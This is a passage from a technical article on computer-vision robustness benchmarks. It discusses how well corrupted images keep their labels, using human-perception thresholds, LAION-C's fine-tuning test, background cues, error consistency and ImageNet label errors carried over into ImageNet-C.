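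VIF estimates how much information a viewer could extract from the altered picture, as a fraction of what the viewer could extract from the original. The method first splits both pictures into layers of coarser and finer detail. It then treats the corruption as doing two things to each layer, weakening the detail and adding noise. The model of human vision is also simple: the viewer sees every layer through a little extra noise. In simplified form, the score is

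VIF = Σ log(1 + g²S ÷ (V + N)) ÷ Σ log(1 + S ÷ N).

Here S is the variance of the original detail, used as a measure of its strength, and g is the factor by which the corruption weakens that detail. V is the variance of the noise the corruption adds, and N is the variance of the noise in the viewer's vision. The sums run over all layers and places in the picture. An untouched picture has g = 1 and V = 0, so its VIF is 1.

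The visual change, Δv, is 1 minus VIF. Hu and colleagues set it to 0 when a separate test finds the change invisible, or when VIF exceeds 1 because the alteration has improved the picture.

A high Δv does not mean that the object has nearly disappeared. For detail with a variance of 100 and viewer noise with a variance of 1, a corruption that adds noise as strong as the detail already gives a Δv of 0.85, while halving the contrast gives only 0.29. Like PSNR and SSIM, the score does not account for which details matter for the label. It covers only changes that weaken detail or add noise locally, not corruptions that move parts of the picture, such as ImageNet-C's elastic transformation.

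### Where recognition starts to drop

Hu and colleagues recruited about 2,000 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk. Each picture appeared for 200 milliseconds, followed by a noise mask, and participants chose between "car" and "not car". For each of eight alterations, the researchers made 1,000 altered pictures, drawing the setting at random from its whole range, and collected five answers per picture. They collected the same number of answers for the original pictures, bringing the total to 80,000. This let them measure human accuracy on the originals under the same time pressure instead of assuming it was perfect.

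The threshold for an alteration is the Δv at which people's accuracy drops significantly below their accuracy on the original pictures. The pictures were sorted by Δv into intervals of equal width, and people's accuracy was calculated in each interval and the resulting curve smoothed. A one-sided binomial test then compared each interval with the originals by calculating the probability of so few correct answers if accuracy had not changed. A probability below 5% conventionally counts as a real drop.

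They also calculated a second threshold, for consistency. This is the Δv at which people start to answer differently than they did for the original image, whether or not their original answer was right.

| Alteration | Accuracy threshold, ImageNet | Consistency threshold, ImageNet | Accuracy threshold, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defocus blur | 0.98 | 0.94 | not tested |
| JPEG compression | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.60 |
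| Gaussian noise | 0.91 | 0.91 | not tested |
| Brightness | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.78 |
| Frost | 0.84 | 0.91 | 0.61 |
| Shift of the colour channels (RGB) | 0.82 | 0.67 | not tested |
| Contrast | 0.77 | 0.28 | 0.63 |
| Colour jitter | 0.48 | 0.48 | not tested |

A worked example in the paper's text gives slightly different values for brightness, 0.80 and 0.86.

The Δv threshold ranges from 0.48 to 0.98 depending on the alteration, so Δv does not measure legibility perfectly. A Δv of 0.8, for example, is harmless for blur in this task but too much for colour jitter. Δv is still useful for comparing pictures under the same corruption, as long as each corruption has its own human data. The thresholds also depend on the photographs. Random subsets of the ImageNet answers gave the same curves as the full set, but CIFAR-10's tiny images have lower thresholds on all four alterations tested.

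For the contrast transformation, people's answers started to change at a Δv of 0.28, but their accuracy didn't fall until 0.77. Presumably, changes from wrong to right roughly cancelled out changes from right to wrong. Average accuracy can therefore stay stable even when people's answers for individual pictures change.

The test can also miss small drops in accuracy. If people classify 95% of the original pictures correctly and an interval contains 250 answers, the test will usually fail to detect a drop of less than about two percentage points.

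### How ImageNet-C compares with the human-tolerated range

Hu and colleagues then calculated Δv for a sample of ImageNet-C images. The brightness corruptions exceed the range that people tolerate. Gaussian noise, defocus blur and frost stay below the limit, so people could have tolerated versions stronger than level 5. On CIFAR-10-C, brightness and frost exceed the tolerated range, while contrast and JPEG compression stay below the limit.

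This is evidence against treating level 5 as unreadable for every type of corruption. *SwordBench* leaves out that level, and its detailed tests use only Gaussian noise and shot noise. For Gaussian noise, at least, people given a fifth of a second could still tell whether the picture showed a car.

Going beyond the range for brightness means only that some pictures are bright enough to lower people's accuracy, which is compatible with ResNet-50 making fewer errors on brightness than on any other corruption. *Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance* (Shen, Hu and colleagues, 2024), a later study by the same group, found that most of ImageNet-C's brightness pictures have a Δv between 0.4 and 0.8, which is below the threshold of 0.87. None of ImageNet-C's defocus blur pictures has a Δv above 0.8, which is well below the threshold of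 0.98 for that corruption.

### Human curves for fourteen corruptions

Deciding whether a picture shows a car is easy, so Shen and colleagues repeated the experiment with the 16 categories that Geirhos and colleagues had used. They again showed each picture for 200 milliseconds, and collected about 70,000 answers on altered pictures and 50,000 on originals from 7,718 participants. Nine of the 14 corruptions come from ImageNet-C's code: Gaussian, shot and impulse noise, four kinds of blur, brightness and frost.

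On all 14 curves, people's accuracy falls slowly as Δv rises, then quickly past a turning point. For noise, that point is at a Δv of about 0.8. The curves for Gaussian, shot, impulse and uniform noise are statistically indistinguishable from one another, as are the curves for five kinds of blur. Motion blur, brightness, frost and two colour changes each have their own curve. Researchers could therefore measure human accuracy once for noise and once for most blurs, and reuse the results. This pattern does not hold for networks, most of which perform better on uniform noise than on Gaussian noise.

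The turning point of 0.8 for noise is lower than the 0.91 threshold that Hu and colleagues found for Gaussian noise. The two studies define the point differently, but one would expect a lower value when people must choose among 16 categories instead of two.

Shen and colleagues divided the Δv scale into 40 intervals and counted an interval as covered if it contained at least 20 images.

| Corruption | Share of the Δv scale that ImageNet-C covers |
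|---|---|
| Brightness | 59.0% |
| Gaussian blur | 56.4% |
| Defocus blur | 53.8% |
| Shot noise | 46.2% |
| Frost | 43.6% |
| Gaussian noise | 43.6% |
| Impulse noise | 38.5% |
| Motion blur | 33.3% |
| Glass blur | 33.3% |

ImageNet-C's Gaussian noise pictures cover 43.6% of the Δv scale, with almost none below 0.5. The range from 0.5 to 0.8 is only 30% of the scale, so some of the pictures must lie above 0.8, where people's accuracy on 16 categories is already falling fast. Noise that stays within the tolerated range for "car or not" therefore appears to exceed it when people choose among 16 categories. This agrees with the rough conversion from the 2017 noise experiment, which put people's accuracy at level 5 well below their accuracy on clean pictures but far above chance.

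### Rankings under full coverage

Shen and colleagues made new test sets that cover more of the scale, and scored each model by its average accuracy over all values of Δv from 0 to 1. This average is the area under the accuracy curve, so every part of the scale counts equally, however many pictures fall into it.

Some models rank differently for Gaussian noise on ImageNet-C than over the full scale. NoisyMix and a newer version of it, both ResNet-50 models trained to withstand noise, have almost the same accuracy on ImageNet-C, but the newer one does better over the full scale. SIN, a ResNet-50 trained on images with altered textures, does better than a related model, SIN_IN_IN, on ImageNet-C but worse over the full scale. Shen and colleagues attribute the differences to ImageNet-C's lack of mild noise.

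Covering the full scale adds the mild pictures that ImageNet-C lacks, but it worsens the problem of unreadable pictures because it extends to a Δv of 1, where no visual information is left by this measure. For noise, a fifth of the score comes from pictures beyond people's turning point, many of which are probably unreadable. A plain average over the scale therefore mixes a model's own mistakes with drops in accuracy that people share.

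### Two scores that use people as the reference

Shen and colleagues deal with this by comparing the model's curve with the human one. The Human-Relative Model Robustness Index (HMRI) measures how close a model comes to people:

HMRI = 1 − (area by which people lead the model) ÷ (area under the human curve).

It counts only those parts of the scale where people do better. A model that matches or beats people everywhere has an HMRI of 1. The Model Robustness Superiority Index (MRSI) covers the opposite case:

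MRSI = (area by which the model leads people) ÷ (area under the model's curve).

Suppose people score 90% up to a Δv of 0.8 and 40% beyond it, while a model scores 80% and 50% over the same two ranges. The area under the human curve is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.80. People lead by an area of 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08, so the HMRI is 0.90. The area under the model's curve is 0.74, and the model leads by an area of 0.02, so the MRSI is about 0.03.

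HMRI is useful for label preservation because it does not penalise a model for errors where people do equally badly, and nobody has to decide which pictures are invalid. But it compares averages, so a model and a group of people can have the same accuracy at a given Δv and still fail on different pictures.

None of the 21 models reached an HMRI of 1 for accuracy under Gaussian noise, but the best three were more accurate than people above a Δv of about 0.85, where human accuracy was already falling. The gaps between models and people were largest for blur. For glass blur, further training on pictures from the full range of strengths raised an ordinary ResNet-50's HMRI from 0.57 to 0.77.

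### What short displays and short lists leave out

The 200-millisecond display suits a comparison with networks, but it understates how well people can recognise objects. In the experiments by Geirhos and colleagues, participants recognised only 77.5% of the cats even in clean colour photographs, and mistook 11.7% for dogs. The researchers expect that people with enough training and unlimited time would equal the networks on such pictures. They add that mixing all noise strengths at random, rather than showing one at a time, probably lowered human accuracy further.

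Dodge and Karam's first experiment suggests that people can recognise more heavily corrupted images when they have more time. In preliminary tests, they found that people were still highly accurate at a noise standard deviation of 100 on the 0 to 255 scale, slightly above level 5 of ImageNet-C's Gaussian noise (about 97), so they extended the range to 200. Later studies have also avoided the shortest display times. Li and colleagues, for example, gave their participants 2.5 seconds.

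*AVROBUSTBENCH* (2025), a benchmark of corrupted videos with sound, tested human recognition on a small set of 30 difficult clips at level 5, the top severity. Participants chose the right description from 20 options about 89% of the time. A single picture with the same corruption would be harder to recognise, because a video shows the scene in many frames and adds a soundtrack.

Short lists of categories overstate how well people recognise objects. When Russakovsky and colleagues had trained annotators classify clean ImageNet photographs, most of the errors came from fine distinctions and from not knowing that a class existed. Corruption would make the fine distinctions harder. Not knowing that a class exists is unrelated to the quality of the image, so an experiment would need to train its participants or give them example photographs.

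No published study seems to have asked people to sort ImageNet-C's pictures into its fine classes. Dodge and Karam's test with ten dog breeds comes closest, and its results suggest that the choice of classes affects which corruptions are harmful. When people only had to spot a car, blur had the highest threshold of all, but accuracy on the breeds fell faster with blur than with noise over the ranges tested. The blur and noise ranges are not on a common scale, so the comparison is only suggestive, though it fits the earlier finding that fine distinctions depend on fine detail.

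A direct test is difficult partly because annotation is slow. According to Dodge and Karam, a person needs about a minute to classify one ImageNet photograph among all 1,000 classes. At that rate, a modest sample of 100 pictures for each of ImageNet-C's 75 combinations of corruption and level would take one annotator 125 hours, and a reliable estimate would need several annotators.

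## When models read images that people cannot

Models sometimes classify an altered picture correctly when most people cannot, as some did with very noisy pictures in Shen and colleagues' experiments. Researchers disagree about whether such pictures are fair test items. They fail the human standard because people cannot solve them, but they meet the signal standard if they contain enough information to work out the label.

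### The case for each standard

Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026), in *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, use human performance to decide which distorted images are recognisable. They took existing data in which people sorted distorted photographs into 16 categories, and rated the difficulty of 65 distortion settings by how far people's accuracy fell from its level on clean images. People did significantly better than chance in 54 of the settings. Xu and colleagues left out the hardest group, where people were only guessing, because they judged that those images contained too little information for recognition. Leaving them out makes sense for comparing the mistakes of people and models, since random guesses are not evidence of how people recognise objects, but the fact that people were guessing does not prove that the information is missing.

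Supporters of the signal standard can cite Wichmann and Geirhos (2023), who remark in *Are Deep Neural Networks Adequate Behavioural Models of Human Visual Perception?* that networks have extracted much more information from images than some vision scientists thought possible.

Human performance also depends on test conditions, such as viewing time. In *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses* (2024), people with unlimited viewing time chose the right label for 98.9% of rotated objects, while five networks averaged 67.1%. The researchers picked the pictures using another network's mistakes, which probably widened the gap. A benchmark that defines validity by human performance would have to specify how long people may look.

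### How LAION-C alters its images

LAION-C, which Li and colleagues presented at ICML in 2025, includes a direct test of the signal standard. They built it because blurred, noisy and compressed pictures are common on the web, so models trained on web images have already seen much of what ImageNet-C tests. Its six distortions are artificial enough to be rare on the web.

| Distortion | What it does | Level 1 | Level 5 |
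|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | Replaces each tile with a piece of another photograph that has a similar average colour | Tile size 4 | Tile size 28 |
| Glitched | Shifts rectangular regions sideways and moves the colour channels apart | 4 regions, shifted by 8% of the width | 20 regions, shifted by 200% |
| Vertical Lines | Redraws the picture as short line segments in the local average colour | 224 columns | 60 columns |
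| Geometric Shapes | Covers the picture with squares, circles, stars and other shapes | 150 shapes | 1,000 shapes |
| Stickers | Pastes pieces of other photographs, 16 pixels wide, at random places | 100 pieces | 1,200 pieces |
| Luminance Checkerboard | Changes the brightness of the cells in a 14 × 14 grid, in a checkerboard pattern | By 50 | By 150 to 255 |

The benchmark contains 273 photographs for each of 16 broad classes, such as bird, boat and bottle. Applying six distortions at five levels each gives 131,040 test items. Li and colleagues removed photographs that showed objects from two classes or required specific cultural knowledge. This should prevent many inherited label errors, but it cannot show whether a label still applies after distortion.

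The levels were tuned so that either people or ViT-B, a mid-sized network, would be at chance on level 5. Which of the two was at chance matters for label preservation. People might still be able to read the pictures if it was ViT-B, but if it was people, the level consists largely of unreadable pictures by design.

### The best people against the best models

Nineteen students each classified 600 distorted pictures, for a total of 11,400 trials. They saw each picture for 2.5 seconds, then had two seconds to choose a class. They practised on different distortions so they could not get used to the ones in the test. Each student saw only two of the six distortions, so the "best person" for a distortion is the best of about six people.

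The table below compares them with the best of the 18 models whose scores the paper lists. The last two columns show ViT-H, a large model, before and after training on the distortions. All figures are averages over the five levels.

| Distortion | Average person | Best person | Best model | ViT-H before | ViT-H after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | 50.8% | 58.0% | 53.6% | 45.2% | 80.6% |
| Glitched | 71.0% | 78.7% | 78.2% | 69.8% | 96.8% |
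| Vertical Lines | 43.6% | 55.3% | 58.2% | 51.2% | 93.6% |
| Geometric Shapes | 34.3% | 40.4% | 81.0% | 64.4% | 89.8% |
| Stickers | 29.1% | 35.7% | 53.4% | 24.6% | 67.4% |
| Luminance Checkerboard | 53.1% | 63.4% | 98.6% | 88.2% | 97.8% |

The best person beat the best model on Mosaic and roughly matched it on Glitched. On Vertical Lines the best model was slightly ahead on average, but people beat every model at the strongest distortion level. The models' large leads were on the two distortions that cover the object and the one that changes its brightness.

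Li and colleagues also tested two vision-language models, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which averaged 54.1% and 50.2%. They told the models that some distortions might make the picture unrecognisable and asked them to guess if unsure. A benchmark that scores such answers against the original label will count some lucky guesses as recognition.

### What the fine-tuning test proves

Li and colleagues fine-tuned ViT-H on distorted ImageNet training photographs to check whether the distortions had destroyed the information needed to predict the label. If a distortion had erased all of that information, training could not have raised accuracy above chance.

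Accuracy rose on all six distortions, including from 19.4% to 90.0% at the strongest level of Vertical Lines. This is good evidence that the information is still in those pictures and that ordinary models fail on them because they cannot use it.

The result for the strongest levels of Mosaic and Stickers is much weaker:

| Accuracy after fine-tuning | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 |
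|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | 96.3% | 93.0% | 88.7% | 69.6% | 47.7% |
| Stickers | 98.8% | 96.5% | 63.7% | 31.8% | 14.3% |

If the model picks one of the 16 classes at random whenever it does not recognize a picture, a score of 14.3% means that it recognized only about 9% of the pictures. The test therefore provides little support for keeping level 5 of Stickers, although it does not prove that the labels of the other pictures are unrecoverable.

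Some of the averages also disagree with the figures by level. For Stickers, the figures by level imply an average of 45% before fine-tuning and 61% after, but the stated averages are 24.6% and 67.4%. For Geometric Shapes, they imply 12% before fine-tuning, but the stated average is 64.4%. An ordinary model also scored slightly higher than the fine-tuned score on Luminance Checkerboard, so the paper's claim that the fine-tuned scores are an upper limit for ordinary models is not quite right.

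### How a meadow can give away a cow

Even a high score after fine-tuning does not show that the object is still recognisable. Suppose a test set contains cows, horses and sheep, and stickers hide the animal in each picture but leave some grass visible. If 60% of the pictures with a certain kind of grass show cows, a model that answers "cow" for all of them will be right 60% of the time, even though it gives the same answer for a horse in the same meadow.

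The model's accuracy is well above chance, so the pictures still contain some signal. But the probability of "cow" given the picture has fallen from nearly 100% to 60%, and LAION-C's own condition for keeping labels is that this probability stays the same. The fine-tuning test can show that some information about the label survives, but the condition requires much more.

Li and colleagues suspect that this happens with Stickers. They found that the stickers cover 66% of the object at level 1 and 92% at level 5. They write that little or no meaningful object information remains at the higher levels, and that some models still find the right class from subtle background cues. Geometric Shapes covers slightly more of the object at level 5 (93%), yet the fine-tuned model scored 73.7% at that level. Perhaps a model can learn to ignore flat shapes more easily than pieces of real photographs.

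The signal can also be something that people would not recognise as object or background. In *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020) kept only the 5% of pixels in each CIFAR-10 picture that mattered most to a network's decision. People could not make out anything meaningful in the remaining pixels, but the networks classified them as accurately as the full pictures. New networks trained only on such pixels also did well on test pictures reduced in the same way. Carter and colleagues therefore call the patterns statistically valid, but warn that a model relying on them may fail outside the benchmark.

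The patterns were specific to the network that selected them. One ResNet-18 classified images from its own selected pixels with 94.8% accuracy, while a second ResNet-18, trained separately, reached 25.8% on the same pixels. The selection may also have revealed part of the answer, because the researchers chose the pixels according to the class the network had predicted.

### Separating the object from its background

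Researchers can find out where the signal comes from by scoring the model on the background alone or the object alone. In *Object Recognition with and without Objects*, Zhu, Xie and Yuille (2016) did both with ImageNet, blacking out the rectangle around each object to make background pictures and cropping to the rectangle to make object pictures. To compare models with people, they merged the 1,000 classes into 127.

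| 127 classes | People | AlexNet, trained on the same kind of picture |
|---|---|---|
| Object only | 81.25% | 75.32% |
| Background only | 18.36% | 41.65% |

People did better than the network with objects, but the network was much better with backgrounds. It had trained on 289,031 background pictures, which gave it an advantage. The black rectangles may also have helped, because a tall, narrow one suggests a bottle more than a car.

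Training strongly affects how much background signal a model uses. With all 1,000 classes, AlexNet scored 14.41% on backgrounds after training on backgrounds, but only 3.83% after training on whole photographs. LAION-C's fine-tuned model is comparable to the background-trained AlexNet, because fine-tuning on heavily covered objects rewards using whatever remains visible.

The fine-tuning test therefore needs a control in which a second model trains on the same photographs with the objects removed before the distortion. If that model scored almost as well, most of the remaining signal would come from the background. LAION-C does not include this control, but *ICONIC-444* (2026) used one like it on pictures of almonds. Networks trained on those pictures with the almonds removed did poorly on every test set, which suggests that the background contained little information about the labels.

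Removing part of a picture can introduce new cues. In *Object-Only Is Not Context-Free*, Meivar and Avidan (2026) kept an object's pixels, replaced everything else with grey, and had models search for other objects of the same category. When the search failed, the model's representation of the object had become more similar to those of objects on plain backgrounds than to those of its own category. The grey had affected the representation even though the researchers read it only at the object's location. Filling the gap with realistic scenery avoids a blank area, but automatic tools often leave traces of the object.

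### How much current models use the background

Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026), in *How Far Is Too Far?*, tested 35 models on 1,137 ImageNet scenes from which the objects had been removed. They supervised the filling of the gaps by hand and kept only backgrounds that passed a visual check. Six representative models predicted the missing object's class 13.3% of the time on average, compared with 0.1% for blind guessing among 1,000 classes. About a quarter of the wrong answers were among the 25 classes most similar to the correct one.

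The same models were 12 to 16 percentage points less accurate on objects without their natural background. Bersch and colleagues also pasted objects into other scenes. Accuracy was 9 to 19 points lower in the least fitting scenes than in the most fitting ones, so the background can hurt accuracy as well as help it.

Models rely on the surroundings most when an object is small. When the background was hidden, the ten models that Meivar and Avidan tested kept between 28% and 67% of their original search accuracy. On average, they kept 20% for the smallest third of objects and 80% for the largest third. A distortion that hides much of an object probably also makes models rely heavily on the scene, because it leaves few useful pixels of the object.

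In *Contextual inference from single objects in Vision-Language models* (2026), removing the background lowered InternVL's accuracy at naming objects from 91% to 76% but raised LLaVA's from 62% to 71%.

Models can also report things that are no longer in the picture. *MissingBench-Verified* (Luo, Guo and Zhou, 2026) edited 452 photographs to remove one essential part of an object. Nine vision-language models recognised the part's absence in only 40% to 70% of the edited photographs, compared with 98% of individual answers from human annotators. A right answer about a covered object may likewise come from what such pictures usually show rather than from what is visible.

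Benchmark makers can use this tendency to filter their data. *Mechanisms of Object Localization in Vision-Language Models* (2026) removes an object from each photograph, fills in the gap and checks whether the model still detects the object. If it does, the photograph is unsuitable for testing whether the model located the object by looking at it.

### Error consistency

Without removing anything from a picture, researchers can look for differences between people and models by checking whether they fail on the same items. *Beyond accuracy* (2020) introduced a measure of this called error consistency, written κ:

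κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) ÷ (1 − expected agreement).

Agreement is the share of pictures that both observers get right or both get wrong. If their errors are unrelated and their accuracies are p and q, the expected agreement is pq + (1 − p)(1 − q). A person with 70% accuracy and a model with 80% would agree on 62% of pictures by chance. If they actually agree on 81%, κ is (0.81 − 0.62) ÷ (1 − 0.62) = 0.5. A κ of 1 means they fail on exactly the same pictures, and 0 means they agree no more than expected by chance.

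*Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (Klein, Meyen and colleagues, 2025) gives κ a more intuitive meaning. When two observers are equally accurate, κ is the share of results that one would have to copy from the other, with the rest being independent.

On LAION-C, the consistency between people and models is reported as 0 to 0.4 in the main text but 0.15 to 0.45 in the appendix. Li and colleagues conclude that the best models use different strategies from people. They could not compare people with each other because only one person saw each picture.

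*Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models* (Wolff, Klein and colleagues, 2026) reports an average κ of 0.43 between people and 0.28 between people and a large OpenCLIP model on the older image sets from *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision*. κ can also vary widely between pairs of people, and it ranged from 0.150 to 0.812 on a visual grouping task in *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026).

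### What a low value says about the label

A low κ can result from a difference in accuracy alone. On Luminance Checkerboard, the average person scored 53.1% and the best model 98.6%. Even if the person had also missed every picture the model missed, κ over all levels would be only about 0.03. *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (2025) attributes at least part of the low consistency between people and models in earlier work to such differences.

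The measure is also noisy. Klein and colleagues found that with 400 trials, the 95% confidence interval for κ still spans about 0.2, and they recommend at least 1,000 trials. When they reanalysed the older image sets, people were still clearly more consistent with each other than with models, but many differences between models could have been due to chance.

Wolff and colleagues argue that a model with superhuman accuracy must be using features that people do not use. Those features can still belong to the object. When the researchers blurred the test pictures before giving them to OpenCLIP, its κ with people rose from 0.28 to 0.37, while its accuracy fell from 78% to 72%, the same as people's. Part of the increase in κ may come from the closer match in accuracy. But they also found that the blur resembles the fine detail people lose when they see a picture for only a fifth of a second,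 so some of the model's advantage may have come from detail that people had too little time to see.

When people misidentify a picture, their wrong answers can help show why. Xu and colleagues found that people often chose the same wrong category under moderate distortion, but hardly ever did under the most extreme distortion. Shared mistakes suggest that the picture has started to look like something else and may be an answer-changing item, while scattered guesses suggest that it is unreadable.

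Human failure is a poor reason to discard LAION-C's Luminance Checkerboard pictures, because nothing covers the object and its details survive wherever the change in brightness has not turned them pure black or white. The most heavily corrupted Stickers pictures are much harder to defend as tests of object recognition, because most of the object is hidden and even the fine-tuned model rarely picks the right class. They would work better as tests of how well a model can guess a hidden object from its surroundings, if the score allows for several plausible answers.

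## Label errors and multi-object photographs carried over from ImageNet

LAION-C excludes photographs that show objects from two of its classes. ImageNet-C has no such filter, so some of its photographs had more than one correct label even before noise or blur was added.

### How a search query became a label

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2020), in *From ImageNet to Image Classification*, trace many of the faults to the order in which ImageNet's makers worked. The makers searched several search engines for a class name, such as "whippet", and its synonyms, then provisionally labelled every photograph they got back "whippet". The paid workers who then accepted or rejected the photographs were told to ignore other objects, did not know what the other classes were, and could not suggest a better label.

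Tsipras and colleagues repeated ImageNet's yes-or-no labeling task with additional labels. For nearly 40% of the photographs, workers accepted another label at least as often as ImageNet's. They accepted far fewer labels when they had to choose among several shown together.

One label is too few when a photograph shows several things. *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet* (Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a photograph labelled "picket fence" that shows a groom and a gown in front of the fence. Classes also overlap. An African elephant with tusks also belongs to the class "tusker", which covers any animal with visible tusks, and "sunglass" and "sunglasses" are two names for the same thing. Some species look so alike that only an expert can tell them apart. *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* describes a photograph labelled "Saharan horned viper" that its annotators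 found to show a sidewinder, which they confirmed by tracing the photograph to a wildlife biologist in Utah.

### What the audits found

People can't easily keep 1,000 classes in mind, so most audits use models to generate candidate labels and ask people to judge them. In *Are we done with ImageNet?*, Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues (2020) narrowed 19 models to six, which together generated 97% of the labels that experts had given to a trial set. They kept the original label without a human check when the models all agreed with it, as happened for about half of the 50,000 photographs. Five crowd workers judged the candidate labels for each of the other 24,889. The resulting "reassessed labels" (ReaL) cover 46,837 photographs, leaving 3,163 with no label.

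Tsipras and colleagues used suggestions from ten models on 10,000 photographs, and asked workers to label each distinct object and pick out the main one. Shankar and colleagues had three trained labellers review every top prediction from 72 models on 20,000 validation photographs. In the newest audit, *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, seven trained annotators drew a box around each object that a person would notice at first sight. The resulting labels are called ReImageNet.

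Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, searched for likely errors instead of relabelling every photograph. They flagged 5,440 photographs for which a trained network scored another class well above the given label, and showed each to five workers. The workers confirmed a problem in 2,916 of them.

| Audit | Photographs that people checked | Several valid labels | Wrong label |
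|---|---|---|---|
| Tsipras and colleagues | 10,000 | 21.6% | no overall figure |
| Shankar and colleagues | 20,000 | 18.2% | no overall figure |
| Beyer and colleagues (ReaL) | 24,889 of 50,000 | 14.9% | 15.7% |
| Northcutt and colleagues | 5,440 of 50,000 | 1.2% | 5.8%, including the 1.2% |
| *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (ReImageNet) | 50,000 | 33.3% | about 12% |

The 15.7% for ReaL comes from a later count in *Hard or Mislabeled?* (Guo, 2026). ReImageNet's 12% amounts to 6,036 photographs. Of these, 2,763 show a single ImageNet class that differs from the label, 1,387 show several classes but not the labelled one, and 1,886 show nothing from any ImageNet class.

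### Why the shares differ

The multi-label share depends heavily on how thoroughly annotators label each photograph. An earlier partial audit by the same group, *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers*, counted every ImageNet object and found a share of about 40%. For the full audit, the group counted only objects that stand out, because annotators had been labelling things a few dozen pixels wide that they could recognise only from context. The ReaL procedure tends to miss objects instead. If every model answers "desk" and the label is "desk", no human checks whether the photograph also shows a mouse on the desk.

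Northcutt and colleagues' 5.8% is low because they checked only the photographs that their network flagged. When experts examined a sample of the other photographs, they found problems in 16%, which raised the estimate for the whole set to nearly 20%. But Northcutt and colleagues count a photograph as an error even if its label is correct, as long as another label is also correct, and more than half of the problems in that sample are of this kind. Without them, the expert figures imply that about 9% of labels are wrong, much closer to ReImageNet's 12%.

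The audits agree more closely on the total number of label errors than on which photographs are mislabelled. Guo compared ReaL and ReImageNet on 48,912 photographs and found 3,008 that are mislabelled according to both, 2,402 according to ReImageNet only, and 4,448 according to ReaL only. Less than a third of the labels that are wrong by at least one audit are wrong by both. A researcher who deletes the mislabelled photographs from ImageNet-C will therefore delete quite different ones depending on the audit.

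Labels based on model suggestions also go out of date. Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues (2022), in *When does dough become a bagel?*, reviewed all 676 answers from a large model that counted as mistakes under Shankar and colleagues' labels. In 221 cases the model had given an answer that no earlier model had suggested, and in 140 of these a panel of five accepted the new answer or rejected the existing label. After a full review, 298 of the 676 were no longer clear mistakes, and the model's accuracy rose from 96.3% to 97.9%. About 40% of the remaining mistakes were obvious, so label problems did not account for all of the model's mistakes.

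### One wrong label in 75 copies

ImageNet-C contains the sidewinder photograph 75 times, each time labeled "Saharan horned viper", so a model that correctly identifies the snake is marked wrong every time. By ReImageNet's count, about 450,000 of the benchmark's 3.75 million items have a label error inherited from ImageNet. The benchmark's size does not average these errors out, because every copy of a photograph repeats the same error.

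Suppose a share n of the photographs has wrong labels and a model never gives those wrong answers. If its accuracy on the correctly labelled photographs is a(s) at severity s, with s = 0 for clean images, its measured accuracy is

A(s) = (1 − n) × a(s).

The measured drop is then

A(0) − A(s) = (1 − n) × [a(0) − a(s)].

With n = 12%, a model whose true score falls from 90% to 50% appears to fall from 79.2% to 44.0%, a loss of 35.2 percentage points instead of 40. The order of the models does not change, because every score shrinks by the same factor.

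Wrong labels change the corruption error (CE), which divides a model's error by AlexNet's, because mislabeled images count as errors for both models. If a model's true error is 60% and AlexNet's is 80%, the true CE is 75%. With 12% of labels wrong (n = 0.12), the measured errors are 64.8% and 82.4%, which gives a CE of 79%. Wrong labels therefore make a better model look closer to AlexNet than it is. They don't change the relative CE, which divides one drop in accuracy by another, so the factor 1 − n cancels.

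### Models that have learned the labelling habits

The calculation assumes that models never reproduce a wrong label, but models trained on ImageNet often do. Their training photographs went through the same search-and-confirm process, so a model can learn which label it tends to assign. Beyer and colleagues worked out how often a model would match ImageNet's label if it picked at random among the valid ones. For photographs labelled "desktop computer", which usually also show a monitor and a keyboard, it would match 29.9% of the time. Two of the strongest models they tested matched it 71.1% of the time.

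The figures in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* show the same for labels that are plainly wrong. EVA-02, a model trained on ImageNet's labels, matches about 43,900 of the original labels on photographs that contain some ImageNet object. At most 42,600 of those matches can be on correctly labelled photographs, so at least 1,300 must be on the 4,150 photographs whose label names something absent. EVA-02 therefore gives the wrong label for at least 31% of those 4,150. Its accuracy barely changes when it is scored against the new labels instead of the old ones (91.38% versus 91.33%), while the accuracy of Qwen3-VL, a vision-language model, rises by six points.

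Northcutt and colleagues compared 34 models on only those photographs for which workers had agreed on a label different from the original. NASNet ranked first by the original labels but 29th by the corrected ones, and the small network ResNet-18 went from last to first. Part of this reversal may have occurred because a ResNet-50 had flagged the photographs and proposed the corrections, which favours networks that resemble it. On the full validation set, correcting the labels left the ranking practically unchanged.

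To allow for learned habits, let h(s) be the share of mislabelled photographs for which the model gives the wrong label that the benchmark expects. Measured accuracy becomes

A(s) = (1 − n) × a(s) + n × h(s).

The table continues the example with n = 12%. In it, h falls from 33% on clean images to 10% on corrupted ones, a drop that is invented but plausible.

| Accuracy measured on | Clean | Corrupted | Drop |
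|---|---|---|---|
| Correctly labelled photographs only | 90.0% | 50.0% | 40.0 points |
| All photographs, wrong labels never matched | 79.2% | 44.0% | 35.2 points |
| All photographs, wrong labels sometimes matched | 83.2% | 45.2% | 38.0 points |

Two models that are equally robust on correctly labelled photographs can show different accuracy drops under corruption, and the one that has learned to reproduce ImageNet's labelling errors looks more fragile. Its measured drop exceeds the true one only if its rate of matching wrong labels falls by more percentage points than its accuracy on correctly labelled photographs. How quickly that rate falls under corruption is an open question, but it probably falls quickly if the matches depend on faint cues in the photograph.

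### When corruption hides only the labelled object

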